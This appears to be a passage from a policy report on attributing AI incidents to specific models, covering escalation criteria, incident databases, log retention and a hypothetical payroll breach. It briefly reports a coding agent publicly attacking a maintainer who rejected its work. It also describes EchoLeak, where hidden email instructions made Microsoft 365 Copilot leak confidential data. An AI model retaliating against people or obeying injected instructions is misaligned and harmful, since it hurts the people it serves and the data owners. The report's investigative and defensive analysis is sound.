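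The researchers tried the criteria on ten real incidents. One involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, yet the incident still produced an alert. It is harder to understand why the researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Their reason was that nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but their own rule is to keep uncertain cases open.

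The sixth criterion also looks too broad. Read literally, it applies to any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however mild the harm. If a few of the payroll company's 40,000 victims lived abroad, the breach would be escalated.

Public accusations can make cooperation between countries harder. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* therefore recommends that governments open a prearranged technical channel before publicly attributing an incident with a plausible foreign link. They could then exchange limited evidence while the finding is still only "possible".

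### Records that would improve attribution

Public databases rarely identify the model precisely. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, has four core fields for the people and systems involved: developer, deployer, harmed parties and implicated systems. The October 2026 *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to put a model's name under implicated systems and warns them not to infer a developer from a system's style or popularity.

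That caution leaves many incidents without a named developer. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reports mention Meta but not the tool that made the scam. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores and a confidence rating to the database's entries, but these can't supply a model name missing from the original news reports.

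Official reports don't necessarily include the version either:

| Record | Developer | Model | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Own field | Under implicated systems, if known | No core field |
| SB 53 report | The company reporting | Not a required item | Not a required item |
| EU code report | The company reporting | Required | Not a separate item |
| Report recommended by Ezell and colleagues | Follows from the model | Exact model | Exact version |

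Gomez and colleagues compare AI incident data with medical reports, which can link a side effect to a particular batch of a drug. The AI data is closer to recording that "a medicine caused harm".

Ezell and colleagues recommend three kinds of record for AI agents:

- **Activity logs** cover prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions and the workings of the harness, with times and an identifier for the model.
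- **System documentation** includes a log of changes to each version, along with settings such as the random seed, which investigators need to rerun an incident.
- **Tool information** covers each tool's version, what the agent did with it, how the agent got access and any errors.

In the payroll case, a version identifier in the chatbot's log would raise the claim about its version from "probable" to "established". The other records would help explain what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Outsiders couldn't tell from public information whether the model had misidentified the instructions as a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

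### How long to keep logs

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Suppose the payroll intruder used a chatbot with the same policy on March 3. The company discovers the breach on March 20, and a police request reaches the provider on April 10. The provider would have deleted the log about a week earlier unless it had detected a violation, and a polite email to an accountant probably wouldn't look like one.

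Keeping every log for a year would solve that problem, but the provider would then hold about twelve times as many private conversations. These conversations would include medical questions, business secrets and confessions, nearly all from people who had not harmed anyone. Thieves could steal them, and governments could demand them for other purposes.

Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for a short period by default, and for longer when an investigation begins or when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. They would remove sensitive details from incident reports and give fuller logs only to investigators. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, and strict eligibility rules could keep likely attackers from getting such agreements.

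This approach seems better than keeping everything, if investigators can quickly order a provider to preserve records. The "possible" stage of a graded rule would give them that power. In the payroll case, an order on March 21 would have saved the log. Providers could also keep a digest of each output after deleting the text, but the digest would match only an exact copy of the email.

None of this creates a record when someone runs a model privately. A law could require downloadable software to keep logs, but an attacker could turn off the logging or delete the logs. Stricter logging of hosted models might even push careful attackers towards local ones.

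Other companies may still hold useful records. The firm that rented out the payroll intruder's server may have logged who paid for it and when it was running, and a model-sharing site may have logged which account uploaded an altered copy. Open-weight developers can preserve their original weights, training records and secret fingerprint prompts for later comparison. These records could help investigators trace the downloaded model's ancestry or find its user, but they wouldn't show what the model did that night.
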